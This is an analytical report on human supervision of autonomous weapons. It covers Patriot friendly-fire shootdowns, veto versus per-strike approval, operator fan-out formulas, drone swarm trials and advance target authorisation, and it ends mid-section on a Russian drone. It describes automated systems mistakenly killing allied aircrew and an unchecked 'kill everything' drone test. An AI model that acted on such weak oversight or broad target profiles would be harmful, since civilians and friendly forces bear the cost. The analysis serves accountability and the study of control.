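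If Hawley is right, the units had improvised a form of per-strike approval in which readying a launcher authorised it to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, so nobody decided to fire. In Central Command's account, several people confidently made the same wrong decision.

False tracks were not rare during the campaign. The AI Incident Database includes an account from a witness named Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs said some of the missiles on the screens did not exist and others were American aircraft.

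### What the inquiries found about supervision

The Tornado's crew died even though the Patriot's supervisors followed their rules. Central Command concluded that the supervisors had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed and also examined the resources available to the Patriot crew.

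Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, based on types found all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the challenge but was faulty, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not refer to the firing mode.

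The inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's own board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

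The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine ballistic missiles the units engaged did any damage. But it called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a month in which nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties. About 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate matters. If the software misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, the same proportion as in the actual engagements.

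The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant new software, displays and training. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force had already taken the blunter step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorisation, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war, although Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

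The Army later gave crews more oversight of firing decisions and taught them to question the system's output. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, but the incident is weak evidence about Patriot because New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported conflicting accounts of whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

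### Which mode Octopus and Bullfrog use

Among Ukraine's new weapons, the British-Ukrainian interceptor drone Octopus is the strongest candidate for a weapon that fires unless a supervisor stops it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says its designers meant it to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and compares it with the American category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Other sources describe more limited autonomy. RUSI writes that Octopus uses image recognition to guide itself over the last stretch to the target. Ukraine's General Staff, in Ukrinform's *Octopus interceptor drone proves its effectiveness in combat conditions*, mentions an automatic target-tracking module. Both descriptions would also fit an interceptor whose operator picks every target. The claim that Octopus needs no approval rests on the opinion article, and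 it remains unclear what a supervisor could do to stop an interception.

Other Ukrainian interceptors clearly need a person to start the attack. The operator of the "one-click" interceptor tested in the Kharkiv region gives the command to engage, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, in which software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. When the pilot let go of the controls, the drone flew itself at the target. *Interceptor Training and Employment*, an April 2026 white paper in a NATO lessons-learned library, warns that such aids "cannot substitute for baseline fundamentals" and recommends certified pilot-navigators.

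The US Marine Corps's Bullfrog is a robotic turret that the American company Allen Control Systems builds around a machine gun. TechSpot reports that it detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator, who must approve firing (per-strike approval). Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, instead calls the gun "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", and JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents it as an autonomous weapon already in the field. The company's statement that an operator must approve firing is the most specific of these accounts, so it is the best guide to the Marines' version. If the gun also has a setting in which it fires unless an operator stops it, American policy would class it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 exempts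 such weapons from senior review when they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so the Marines could probably use that setting against drones without senior review. The exemption covers only weapons that target objects, not people.

Bullfrog's short range will make it hard to keep requiring an operator to approve each target. Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* gives its maximum effective range as 800 metres, which a drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses in 16 seconds. If ten drones arrived together, the operator would have 1.6 seconds for each. The operator could choose targets before they come within range, but a unit that expects large raids has a reason to prefer that the weapon fire unless the operator stops it.

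Pressure for speed also comes from senior leaders. In a November 2026 memo, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers permission to use these weapons and does not set firing modes. Still, an official who asks for a slower and safer arrangement may now have to explain the delay.

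### When a veto is real

The Tornado's case shows that a supervisor needs more than time to stop a mistaken attack. By the British estimate, the Patriot crew had about a minute for a single target, far more than a supervisor would get in most rows of the table. But they had no good way to find out that the software was wrong. The symbol on the screen and the missing reply both suggested a missile, and the crew had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider view.

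A supervisor therefore needs information that does not depend on the software's classification, such as a second sensor, a list of returning flights or a voice link to the people controlling the aircraft. These sources must also be independent of each other, so that an error in one does not cause errors in the rest. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake about White's jet, and their agreement made it more convincing.

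The supervisor must also feel free to use the time available. The Army's training pushed Patriot crews to fire early. Waiting could have saved the Tornado, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. If crews knew the last moment at which an interceptor would still work, they could keep checking until then.

Keeping supervisors attentive is harder. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through such a shift and then grasp a complicated situation at once. Without good training, he writes, the result is a "de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. Supervisors who distrust the software may also stop shots that are needed against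 a mass attack.

Legal formulas for human intervention often miss these points. JURIST lists several from the academic literature, including an ability to cancel or suspend attacks, "sufficient time for deliberation" and a power to intervene "at any point in time". A weapon could satisfy the weakest of these even if its supervisor had no time to press the stop button. Requiring sufficient time is much better, provided that someone works out the time for the largest raid the unit expects.

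It is also hard to tell from ordinary records whether a veto works. The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. A similar rate is more ambiguous for a veto, because a supervisor who never stops a shot may have excellent software or may have stopped paying attention. Commanders could test this by including friendly aircraft that look like missiles in exercises and counting how often supervisors stop the shot.

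### From defending a ship to attacking a truck

The argument for giving a supervisor a veto, instead of requiring approval before the weapon fires, is strongest when not firing is likely to be the worse mistake. If a ship's crew fail to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, it may kill many of them. The Cipher Brief makes the same argument about defending against mass drone raids, where waiting for approval of every interception could lead to more deaths than letting the weapon fire under set rules.

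Failing to decide in time usually does less harm in an attack than in defence. If nobody decides whether to fire on a truck behind the front, the truck drives on, and the army may get another chance to hit it. The truck may carry shells that kill soldiers the next day, but that loss is rarely as immediate or as certain as the loss from a missile hitting a ship. Firing by default in an attack therefore gives up a person's check on the target for a smaller benefit.

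The targets differ as well. A fast object diving at a warship is rarely civilian, though the 2003 shootdowns show that it may be friendly. A truck on a road looks much like other trucks, and people may be sitting in it or walking past. A weapon built for the first kind of target could easily be used on the second. TechSpot describes company footage in which Bullfrog switches from targets in the air to targets on the ground, where the same gun and software are far more likely to be aimed near civilians.

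A ship's crew sit close to the weapons they supervise and are connected to them by cable. Someone supervising an attack drone needs a radio link over enemy ground, so jamming removes the supervisor's ability to stop an attack. Jamming is also one reason armies want autonomous drones.

Some attacks are close to defence. A rocket launcher preparing to fire on a town may leave defenders only a minute or two, and people could die if the defenders delay. The case for relying on a supervisor's veto is stronger there if the launcher is easy to recognise, the area is clear of civilians and the communications link is likely to hold. That case does not extend to every vehicle that might be useful to the enemy. The Army once used a firing mode designed for nuclear war in the sky over Kuwait, which was crowded with friendly aircraft, without working out what would be different there. A road contains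 more things that could be mistaken for a target than that airspace did.

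## One operator supervising many drones in routine operation

On most missions, drones spend far more time travelling, searching, avoiding obstacles and flying home than attacking. In supervised autonomy, software does much of this routine work while a person watches and steps in for exceptions, such as a blocked route or a failing battery, so one person can look after several drones. The number depends on how often the drones need help, how long each request takes to handle and whether requests come at the same time.

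### Supervising the flight and permitting the strike

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2019 that American military drones usually needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and drone operations. DARPA's CODE programme tested having one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. In some trials, the aircraft had neither communications nor satellite positioning, so they presumably relied on instructions they already had.

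The arms manufacturer BAE Systems describes an imaginary mission with supervised autonomy in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026). An operator tells a team of drones to find mobile air-defence systems in an area and recommend how to attack them. One drone detects an unfamiliar radio signal and moves to receive it better, while another goes to look. Software keeps revising the plan to allow for endurance, sensor coverage and radio links. Once the drones have found a target, worked out a safe route and chosen which of them should strike, they wait for a person's permission.

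In this design, a separate program checks every proposed action against fixed rules, including the limits of the operating area and the requirement that a person authorise any strike. Engineers could therefore improve the search software without changing the authorisation requirement. But the program cannot check how carefully the person authorising a strike looked at the target.

If the operator does nothing, the drones keep flying and searching but don't attack. The operator supervises the flight ("on the loop") but must approve any strike ("in the loop"). A claim that one person "controls" 20 drones may therefore refer only to supervising their flight, which is much easier to do for many drones at once than approving strikes.

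### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage the *fan-out*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring its performance back up. The formula is:

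fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. During those 9 minutes, the operator can attend to nine other drones for 1 minute each, so one operator can handle ten drones.

The formula assumes identical robots that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. If one of the ten drones can be left for only 4 minutes, the fleet fails this check, because the operator needs 9 minutes to attend to the other nine.

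Even with identical drones, ten is a ceiling, because supervising that many leaves the operator no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can supervise seven without exceeding that threshold.

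Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different formula, which divides activity time by interaction time and does not add one. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, including any progress while the person is still attending to it. If a drone keeps working during the minute the operator attends to it, its activity time is 10 minutes and the answer is again ten. If it stops for that minute, the answer is nine, because one of the ten drones is always idle.

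Olsen and Wood also found that tests of a robot on its own exaggerate neglect time. They put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long each robot took to arrive or get stuck. In practice, users stepped in much sooner. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it only short trips because they did not trust it with long ones. For the same reason, a fan-out estimate based on a manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can fly unaided may be too high.

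Interaction time also varies. It includes working out which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving the problem and sending a command. Olsen and Wood expect the first two steps to take longer as the fleet grows, so doubling the neglect time would less than double the number of robots a person can manage.

### Time lost to waiting

Cummings and Mitchell add the time a drone spends waiting for the operator:

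fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a drone waits 2 minutes per request, the divisor in the example rises from 1 minute to 3, and the fan-out falls from ten drones to four. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

The second formula counts all waiting as operator time. This is reasonable when the operator sits idle because they have missed a problem, but less so when drones wait in a queue, because the operator is then working on other drones and the formula already counts that work. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many drones someone can control.

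Twelve people took part in the test, nine of them serving officers or members of an officer training corps. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The drones followed a planned route, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The longest delays occurred when participants didn't notice a problem. These averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for delays in a queue. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a danger area.

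When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the busier session into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much help the computer gave. Only three people used each version of the software, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages. Even in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, participants still missed other problems and the predicted fan-out fell by 36 percent.

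Another version of the assistant, meant to save participants' attention, highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help, and long queues formed late in the session.

### When ten drones need help at once

Both formulas use averages, which suit drones that need help at different times. Suppose ten drones each need a minute of help every ten minutes, one after another, so that none has to wait. Then a jammer blocks satellite positioning across the whole area, and all ten need help at once. The operator has the same ten minutes of work as before, but the last drone waits nine minutes. At 15 metres a second, it flies about eight kilometres in that time.

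Drones in the same area often have the same problem at the same time, because they face the same weather and enemy and use the same radio network. An operator's average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether one person can supervise them all. A better test is how long the last drone can safely wait when they all need help. A single command to the whole group can shorten that wait. If ten drones are being jammed, for example, sending them all out of the area together may take one minute instead of ten.

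### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that developed swarms of small flying and ground robots for fighting in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two swarm commanders during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

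The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the training site as a model on a table. The commander issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building, instead of steering individual robots. Software chose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. Because one order could move many robots, the commander could supervise far more of them than the fan-out formula allows for machines that work independently.

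Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold. The share was much higher when many robots needed attention at once. It was 16 percent during a 35-minute period on 16 November, when the plan was to launch all 91 physical robots together and keep as many as possible moving while important visitors watched.

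Part of that increase came about because visitors were watching. Robots launched together tend to block each other's paths. The commander would normally have waited for them to clear, but this time stepped in early to get the swarm moving.

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network that linked the robots had been failing, and the team had switched to just 30 simulated robots. The commander was trying to issue orders while the system kept malfunctioning, which made this small swarm harder to manage than a large one that worked. Later in the same shift, physical drones began to fall, probably because of the wind. Teammates asked the commander to order the drones back, but the display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not give the order until someone restored the data.

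One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose robots. It would assign real and simulated robots to the same job, so the commander sometimes had to pick out simulated drones one by one. A mistake could have launched a real drone close to the safety crew. Having to think about individual robots removed much of the advantage of commanding a swarm.

The 3 percent figure is only a rough guide. The job was mainly visual, but the researchers could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload with a model. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the job harder.

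The swarm's commander also had help from other team members, who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and set up the software that passed on the commander's orders. The swarm mixed physical and simulated robots, and not all of them were active at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another system in the programme, uses the same exercise to examine whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Such ratios include only commanders, so an army deciding how many soldiers it needs would have to add the rest of the crew.

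Identifying targets was also unusually easy for the robots. DARPA put up printed tags, similar to square barcodes, to represent enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots read each tag and looked up what it stood for. The exercise showed that one person could direct the movement and searching of a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person could tell an army truck from a civilian one at the same time.

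### Newer experiments with smaller fleets

Two 2026 experiments examined what one person can keep track of. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six professional drone pilots to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots used a headset that showed a miniature of the site, with each drone's position, route and warnings. They managed five to ten drones and stayed aware of the situation. With more, they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them.

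Waiting for alerts works if the software recognises every problem that matters. It is a poor way to catch a drone that is doing the wrong thing without detecting the error, because that drone raises no alert. The pilots also worked in a mapped environment with planned routes and no enemy, so five to ten drones per pilot is probably too high for a battlefield.

The design of the display affected what pilots noticed. In an early version, selecting a drone made the view centre on it, zoom in and follow it. This got pilots to the problem faster, but they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the view change more gently. They also limited pilots to flying one drone by hand at a time, while the others continued, held their position or returned home.

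Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how changes in the number of drones affect mental workload. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Compared with no change, participants did worse when the number rose by eight and better when it fell by eight. They generally rated a clip as at least as demanding when it followed one with slightly more drones as when it followed one with the same number, as if some of the effort of watching the larger group had carried over.

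The participants were members of the public recruited online, and software could easily report a missing drone. The result is still relevant when an operator goes off duty or loses a link and a colleague takes over the drones. If it holds in real missions, handing over two drones at a time should cause fewer mistakes than handing over eight together. The result also supports leaving operators some spare capacity. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo similarly suggest that operators who share a group of robots may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

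These results are compatible with those from the much larger swarm at Fort Campbell, because Xu's pilots were trying to track individual drones, while the OFFSET commanders mostly directed groups. Group orders suit searching a town, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to attack a particular vehicle, which someone has to examine individually.

### Delivery drones as a comparison

Supervising civil delivery drones involves flying but no decisions about force. According to *GURU*, American rules for small drones bar anyone from operating the controls, acting as the responsible pilot or serving as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that using delivery drones at scale makes business sense but requires one person to be responsible for many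 of them.

Delivery suits high ratios of drones to operators because the drones can repeat known routes, nobody is trying to jam them or shoot them down, and a drone in trouble can often turn back or land. These conditions lengthen neglect time, which is how long a drone can be left without the operator's attention. A ratio that proves safe for parcel delivery would therefore be a poor guide to the front line, where conditions may differ from anything in testing.

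### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave it high-level directions (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). F-22s will be the first aircraft the Air Force uses to control these drones (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). Four of the drones are also taking part in their largest evaluations so far (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*).

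The October flight showed that the control link and the commands work, but it gives little evidence of how many drones a pilot could manage in combat. An F-22 has one seat, so the pilot must also fly the fighter, watch for threats and talk on the radio. During these tasks, the drones have to operate without the pilot's attention. The OFFSET commanders, by contrast, worked on the ground and had no aircraft to fly.

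Pilots must also know which software is flying the drone. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched in mid-flight between programs made by Anduril and Shield AI and completed the same mission tasks under both, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). This lets the Air Force change software suppliers without changing aircraft. But if the two programs respond differently to the same order, a pilot who has lost track of the switch may expect the wrong behaviour.

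The Lieber Institute describes both programs as having a human "on the loop" and writes that they propose actions but do not authorise lethal force by themselves. That description fits a human who supervises the flying (on the loop) and must approve an attack (in the loop). The account rests largely on the manufacturers' descriptions of their products, and the approval requirement could turn out to be a setting that the Air Force can change.

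### How strike decisions use up the operator's time

Requiring permission for each strike reduces the number of drones one person can supervise, because reviewing a target takes time. The drone in the earlier example needs 1 minute of attention in every 10, or 6 minutes an hour. The table shows how many such drones an operator could manage, for different review times per target, if each drone also found one possible target an hour.

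| Review time per target | Attention per drone each hour | Most drones, with no spare time | Most drones, if busy 70 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 10 | 7 |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 8 | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 3 | 2 |

These figures still depend on requests arriving evenly. If three drones each find a possible target at the same time and each review takes five minutes, the operator won't get to the third target for ten minutes, and a moving truck will probably have left by then.

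Better flight software lets one operator supervise more drones, but the gain is smaller when the operator must also review targets. Suppose the software halves the time each drone needs for flying, from 6 minutes an hour to 3. With no targets to review, the maximum doubles from 10 drones to 20. If each drone also needs a 5-minute target review every hour, the maximum rises only from 5 to 7, because most of the operator's time now goes to reviewing targets.

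A commander who wants one operator to run eight drones instead of five can cut each review from five minutes to one. This requires no change to the drones, and a person would still approve every strike.

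## Authorisation in advance, by target, place and time

Under advance authorisation, a commander permits a weapon, before launch, to attack defined kinds of target within a set area and time. The weapon then finds and attacks them without further approval. Commanders can use this method when jamming or distance is likely to cut the link to the drone, because even a one-minute review requires a working link.

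### What a permission contains

For a truck on a road behind the front, a complete permission might be to attack up to two six-wheeled army trucks, on one four-kilometre stretch of road, between 14:00 and 14:20. It has four limits:

- The **target profile**, here the outline of a certain truck on camera, determines what the drone could mistake for a target.
- The **area** determines which people and vehicles the drone can come across.
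- The **time window** determines how much can change after the commander last had good information.
- The **number of engagements** caps the damage if the other limits turn out to be wrong. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but a commander who launches ten has authorised ten attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks that commanders can meet their legal duties only if the limits on target, place and time are strict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the window. They must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. A commander may be able to do this for one road over 20 minutes, but could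 hardly do it for a whole province over a day.

Armies have mostly limited autonomous weapons to easier cases. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and almost all have an operator who can step in. When a drone searches a road for trucks without a communications link, it moves around, no operator can step in, and civilians may be present unless the road is closed to them.

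### Mines, kill boxes and Harpy

Armies have long authorised attacks in advance, most simply by laying mines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a person arms them and something in their surroundings, such as weight, later sets them off. Soldiers who lay an anti-vehicle mine know exactly where it is, but its target profile is crude, so an army truck or a loaded tractor may set it off, perhaps years after the war. Many states restricted and later banned anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them.

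A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which commanders have cleared attacks in advance. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, who needed to coordinate aircraft and artillery quickly. Commanders place the box where they know or expect targets to be. Its listing gives the headquarters that set it up, the altitudes and the times, according to FlyAndWire (2025), a hobby site that summarises American doctrine. ALSA, the US military centre behind the procedures, explains that aircraft can attack ground targets in a "blue" kill box without further coordination with that headquarters. The pilot must still find and identify the target, and can hold fire if, for example, a bus pulls up beside it.

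Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has no pilot. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the radar is. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts this with homing missiles, which a person directs and which have only a short flight to find the target. A smaller version of Harpy can stay in the air for at least 80 minutes, according to Palladyne AI's *Mini HARPY*.

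An air-defence radar's signal makes a good target profile because few civilian objects, and no bystanders, transmit anything similar. But the signal doesn't show who is nearby, so Harpy could attack a radar beside a block of flats as readily as one in a desert. Mini Harpy also carries a camera and can attack objects that don't transmit, so it loses part of the advantage of targeting by radar signal, although it has a mode with a human in the loop.

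| Practice | What the commander decides | What the commander may not know | Who checks the target last | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Where to lay it and what sets it off | Which vehicle will set it off, and when | Nobody | Often never, unless the mine disarms itself |
| Kill box | The ground, airspace and times | What pilots will find there | The pilot | When the time runs out or headquarters closes the box |
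| Harpy | Where to send it and which radars to attack | Where the radar is and who is near it | Nobody | At the latest, when the weapon runs out of fuel |
| Attack drone without a link | The profile, area, time and number of attacks | Which object will match, and who is near it | Nobody | When the window closes, if the software enforces it |

An attack drone without a communications link can be limited to a set area and time, as in a kill box, but nobody looks at the target just before the strike. The drone may also be searching for trucks, which are much harder than radars to tell apart from civilian objects.

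### How permission goes stale

Permission goes stale when conditions change after the commander's last check. Suppose an area contains no civilians at that check, and civilians then arrive at random, on average once in two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t ÷ T)

Here *t* is the time since the last check, *T* is the average time between arrivals and *e* is about 2.718. For a 20-minute window, *t* ÷ *T* is 20 ÷ 120, or one-sixth, which gives a chance of about 15 percent. For two hours, the chance is 63 percent. It is below 100 percent because arrivals are random, so some two-hour periods have several and others have none.

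The table gives the chance of at least one arrival for three places, including a window as long as Mini Harpy's minimum endurance.

| Average rate of arrivals | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| One every two hours | 15% | 49% | 63% |
| One every ten minutes | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A commander can also use the formula to set the window. With one arrival every two hours, the window must be shorter than about six minutes to keep the chance below 5 percent. If arrivals are spread evenly over the ground, halving the area and cutting the window from 20 minutes to 10 reduces the chance from 15 percent to about 4 percent.

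People tend to arrive in clusters. A road fills when a shift ends or an evacuation begins, and a first strike may bring neighbours and an ambulance just before a second drone arrives. An average over a quiet week would badly understate the risk at these times.

The formula also counts arrivals, but the danger depends on who is there when the drone strikes. If one car enters every two hours and leaves after five minutes, the chance of finding a car there at any given moment is about 4 percent. A family sheltering in a barn, however, may stay until the window closes. Even then, the drone harms them only if it mistakes them for a target or strikes something close to them.

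The assumption that the area starts empty may matter most. If the last check missed civilians in a cellar, they are present from the first minute, however short the authorised period.

A longer window also gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 30 civilian trucks an hour use the road, and the software mistakes one in 100 for an army truck. Ten trucks pass in 20 minutes, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent. In two hours 60 trucks pass, and the chance is 45 percent.

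Some Russian cruise missile strikes have been based on old information, although the missiles were not autonomous weapons. Ottinetti, Morhoieva and colleagues (2026), from the human rights groups Project Expedite Justice and Truth Hounds, examined four strikes. In one of them, in June 2023, a missile hit a restaurant in Kramatorsk and killed 13 people, only two of them serving soldiers. An informant had last observed the site more than two hours before impact. The missile's estimated flight time was 9 to 15 minutes, so at least an hour and three-quarters of the delay came before launch, when Russian forces could still have checked again or called off the strike.

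In July 2022, three missiles struck Vinnytsia and killed 29 people. The air-raid alert had come 29 minutes earlier, so anyone at the meeting that Russia said it was targeting had time to leave.

Old information was only part of the problem in Kramatorsk. Civilian deaths were foreseeable even without a last-minute check, because the restaurant was open to the public and full of customers. But Ottinetti and colleagues are right to call for verifying a target again whenever there is a meaningful delay between identifying it, authorising the launch and the expected impact. For a drone without a communications link, the last chance to do this is usually just before launch. The time window should therefore start at the last check of the area, because if the drone takes off an hour later, the information is already an hour old.

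### The ten quadcopters of 2024

A test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut set almost no limit on targets. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to *New Scientist* in June 2026, at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones flew a programmed route to a front-line area, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they would seek out and attack any target there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

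The permission applied to a specific area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as speaking of killing everything "in this particular area". The target profile seems to have been anything the software could recognise as a target. These accounts give no time window, though the drones' batteries would soon have run out and ended the search. If each drone carried one explosive charge, the drones could have made at most ten attacks. None of the accounts names the person who authorised the test.

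The evidence that the test happened as described is thin. The drones sent back no video, so nobody saw what they attacked. The reported toll of a couple of soldiers and a truck is based on later flights by piloted drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) states that Kokhanovskyy "confirmed" the killings, but he is the only source for them. He also has a stake in the subject, since he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is developing a battery of autonomous interceptors.

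His connection to the test is also unclear. AVBrief describes the drones as his company's, while *Ukraine's one-time test* reports that his current company, Aero Center, was not involved. Both could be true if he worked for another company in 2024.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a government might not want to discuss a real test that conflicted with its stated policy. Kokhanovskyy's account has become somewhat more plausible since Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

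If the account is true, a target profile limited to vehicles would have spared the two soldiers, unless they were close to the truck. A smaller area or shorter time window might not have spared them. They were probably lawful targets in any case, since the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers who are not wounded or surrendering.

The missing limits mattered more for other people who could have been there, such as a medic, a soldier with his hands up or a resident who had refused to leave. Any of them might have counted as "everything". Later flights could find bodies, but could not show what the dead had been doing when the drones attacked. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video to check whether an attack was lawful.

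### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. It flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it used to navigate and the code for the kinds of object it would attack.

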